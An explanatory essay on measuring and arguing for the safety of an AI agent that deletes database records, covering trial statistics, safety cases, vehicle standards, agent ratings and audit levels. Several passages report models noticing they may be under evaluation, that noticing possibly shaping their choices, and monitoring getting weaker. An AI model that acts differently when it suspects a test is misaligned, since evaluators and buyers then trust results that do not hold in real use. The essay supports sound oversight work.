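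A trial may also leave out cases that the agent often gets wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 real deletions involves a joint account, and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong because it treats one partner's departure as closing the account. That alone causes two wrong deletions in every 10,000, twice the vendor's limit. If the trial data contained no joint accounts, even a million deletions without an error would not have revealed the problem.

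The system may also change soon. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list small changes that can materially alter the risk, such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. They warn that a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If the database vendor replaced its model every two months, the company could never collect 75 days of evidence about one version from ordinary work. It would have to test each new version on a copy of the database, where the agent can work faster but under less realistic conditions.

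#### Models that suspect a test

A copy of the database that looks real to an employee may not look real to the agent. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model's reasoning may raise the possibility of a test without concluding that there is one, and even that conclusion may not change the model's behaviour. If the possibility came up equally often in real use, the trial could still be representative. The 96 per cent figure is a problem if the suspicion both changes the model's behaviour and arises less often outside tests.

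Some evidence suggests that the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. For Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, Anthropic used tools that examine what happens inside the model, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent. The post argues that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer can't adjust the test results for the effect of awareness.

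Suppose, as an extreme case, that the database agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of its 30,000 trial deletions and is always careful when it does. Only the other 1,200 deletions are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. If none of them is wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/1,200, or 25 wrong deletions in 10,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

Testers could measure the effect by giving the agent the same tasks with and without signs of a test, such as invented customer names, and comparing the results. If its behaviour doesn't change, they have more reason to trust the trial. But they can vary only the signs they know about. In the limitations of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of testing may be more common than it believes.

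### A safety case for the database agent

Clean trials are slow to collect and open to these doubts, so a safety case usually combines them with other evidence. The database company could get by with fewer trials if it added a separate program that checks each deletion against the customer's recent orders and unpaid bills. If the agent attempts a wrong deletion at most once in 1,000 deletions, and the program misses at most one in ten of those, wrong deletions get through at most once in 10,000.

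To be 97.5 per cent confident of the first figure, testers need about 3,700 deletions without an error. To be as confident of the second, they need to plant 36 wrong deletions and see the program block them all. Together, the two tests let them be at least 95 per cent confident that both figures hold, after about 3,700 trials instead of 30,000. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a program that blocks obvious mistakes may miss those the agent makes.

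The top claim of the safety case would be the vendor's claim that fewer than one in 10,000 deletions removes a current customer's record. The company adds that no other action by the agent removes such a record without the same check, and that staff can restore any lost record. The argument divides this top claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and at least one way it could turn out to be false.

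| Claim in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a wrong deletion at most once in 1,000 deletions | 3,700 clean trial deletions on the company's recent records | The trial left out joint accounts, or the agent recognised the test |
| The checking program stops at least nine in ten of these | 36 planted errors, modelled on mistakes by earlier versions, all blocked | The agent and the program both rely on the same incorrect "closed" field |
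| No other action removes a customer's record unchecked | A list of everything the four tools can do, and a test that merges go through the same program | The vendor adds a tool |
| Staff can restore a lost record | A practice restoration from the previous night's backup | The record has already disappeared from later backups when someone notices |
| Someone will notice if the evidence no longer applies | A weekly sample of deletions, and an alert when the model changes | Nobody reads the alert |

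The safety case covers this version of the agent, with these four tools, in this company's database. It expires on 30 June, or sooner if the model, the tools, the checking program or the backups change. For a new model, the company would have to run another 3,700 trial deletions and might have to plant different errors, because the new model may make different mistakes.

Laying out the argument like this makes gaps easier to find. The vendor's original claim covered only deletions, but a merge can also make a customer's record disappear. A reviewer who asks what else could cause the same harm would add merges to the list. An autonomy case, which shows that the agent stays within its level, could support only one line of this table.

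The claim about noticing changes may need the most attention in future, since it relies on someone monitoring the agent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties are weakening in the most advanced models, some faster than they expected. A safety case that relied on reading the agent's written reasoning might become weaker with the next model, even if the monitoring software worked as before.

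### How driving separates classification from approval

Carmakers already use safety cases. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped write, was first published in 2020. It requires developers to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists topics that the safety case must cover, such as how the vehicle handles faults and unusual road users, but it sets no pass mark for driving skill or minimum number of test miles. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicle is on the road, if part of their argument was wrong.

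A developer can therefore state under SAE International's J3016 that it has designed a Level 4 feature, and separately argue under UL 4600 that the feature is safe enough. If the safety argument fails, the feature is still Level 4.

British law makes a similar distinction. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the maker intends a feature of the vehicle to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally. J3016 covers only something like the first condition, the maker's intention. The second condition needs evidence about the vehicle itself.

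The Act also requires the government to set out safety principles. These must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer. That standard is more demanding than matching average crash figures, which include drivers who are drunk, tired or reading their phones. Each authorised vehicle must have an organisation that takes responsibility for how it drives.

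Parliament addressed misleading product names in the same Act. Ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a company commits an offence if it uses them to sell any other vehicle. It is also an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that is likely to make drivers think it can travel autonomously. These rules could protect drivers who are misled by a name such as "pilot", but not those who have grown complacent.

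As of June 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody will know for some time how strictly the government applies the test, or whether the marketing rules change how drivers behave.

### Grading the evidence about an agent

No law requires such an approval for the database agent, but researchers have begun to propose ratings that take evidence into account. AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues, gives each release of an agent between 0 and 7 stripes. It covers 40 "capabilities", meaning engineering features such as time limits on runs, password protection, and controls on actions with real-world effects.

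AI judges rate each feature from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and fixed rules grade the evidence separately. An approval step that sounds excellent in the manual could get a 3 for quality but only the lowest grade for evidence. The ratings add up to a score. Every 12.5 points can earn a stripe, but the agent can't get past certain levels without better evidence of its main safety features.

| Stripes | What the evidence has to include |
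|---|---|
| 0 | The agent lacks a basic feature, or nobody could check it |
| 1 to 2 | Documentation and code |
| 3 to 4 | The developer's own runs, showing that the safety features work |
| 5 to 6 | Tests that other people can repeat, or runs in the assessor's sandbox |
| 7 | Tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor |

An agent with 60 points has enough for four stripes but would stay at two if nobody had shown its safety features working in actual runs. This rule prevents a vendor from using good scores elsewhere to make up for missing evidence.

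Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 publicly available agents, using only their code and documents. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The judges could not decide the level of the other 12 because they had not seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when they saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 did. An agent's rating could therefore depend heavily on which files an assessor collects.

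The scheme also has rules to stop people reading too much into a stripe count. The count must come with its range, its date and the kind of assessor. The count lapses when the developer releases a new version, and after 12 months an assessor must repeat the assessment before anyone reuses the result. Naik and colleagues write that the stripes are not a certificate, a prediction of incidents or a reason to accept an agent for use. They have not yet tested whether agents with more stripes cause less harm, and they set the weights and cut-offs by their own judgement.

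The database agent shows why a buyer should take that warning seriously. The scheme treats the ability to undo actions as an emerging practice, which counts only if it raises the score. A company could therefore stop making backups without losing points, even though a wrong deletion would then be permanent. The stripes also don't include an error rate. Evidence that the approval step works in actual runs would belong in the safety case, but the company would still need its trial deletions.

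### Grading the auditor's confidence

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the companies that develop the most advanced AI, including their internal use of models, their security and how they make decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how confident the auditors are in their findings.

| Level | Typical work | What it could find | What it could miss |
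|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks, mainly testing one system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Intentional concealment, and abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, with interviews, internal documents and repeats of some company tests | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, and problems the auditor did not sample |
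| AAL-3: high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous checks, including unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

The level describes the examination, as it does in the Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company with a clean AAL-1 audit might also be safer than one with a clean AAL-2 audit, although outsiders would have less reason to believe it. People are likely to misread the name, because "AI Assurance Level 3" sounds like a property of the AI. Brundage and colleagues found that someone had already used the term to mean something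 very different.

In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 finding, the auditors say that in three weeks of testing from outside, they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. This is much harder to misread than the label, because a reader can see how long the auditors looked, what access they had and which danger they were looking for. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

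An audit of a company may not settle the database company's question. An auditor might correctly find that the model's developer has excellent security, even though the vendor's agent deletes joint accounts. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools. Strong controls can also keep the risk from a worrying model low.

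Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

#### The auditors due by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to form an internal team for the same purpose. By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The deadlines appear in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

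The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, a month after they hire the auditors, so an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed minimum to check against. Each company will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January.

The deadlines implement an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The deadlines don't specify what the auditors may examine, whether they will publish their findings or what happens if those findings are bad. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by giving one three weeks of outside access or by having a team work inside the company for years. By early December, the commitment was evidence that the companies intended to let outsiders check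 their models, but a buyer could not yet cite results from any such check.

### When a safety case is only paperwork

One fair objection to safety cases is that a company may write one to satisfy a regulator without learning anything about its product. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards and left many others unresolved. They had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they ended up documenting what they already believed.

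An AI vendor has a commercial reason to choose favourable trials, write an argument around them and pay a friendly reviewer to approve it. The result could be a long document full of evidence that reassures a buyer more than "Level 4" would but is just as wrong. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies not be able to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that a separate body oversee the auditors.

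An independent reviewer does not help much if they only confirm that every section is complete. The database company could instead pay a reviewer to look for cases where the argument fails, such as a joint account or a customer who has moved abroad. It could also put a false statement in the draft to see whether the reviewer finds it, just as it plants wrong deletions to test its employees.

The company can also check the safety case against experience. If the true rate is one wrong deletion in 10,000, staff should expect about three in the first 30,000. If they find eight, the safety case is probably wrong, because eight or more would occur only about 1 per cent of the time at the claimed rate. The company should then stop or restrict the agent until someone finds the cause. Staff have to look for these errors by sampling completed deletions, because a customer whose record has vanished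 may leave without complaining.

The amount of work should also depend on what could go wrong. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) sort uses of agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, from providing information that is easy to check to work that could cause irreversible harm, as in hospitals. Their framework sets out what evidence to expect at each stage of an agent's development and when to pause and decide whether to continue. They have not yet tested whether following it reduces harm. By that principle, the agent that chooses pictures for a company newsletter might need a paragraph and a way to remove a bad picture. The database agent might need two pages and a few thousand trial deletions, and a hospital using the same software for patient records would need much more.
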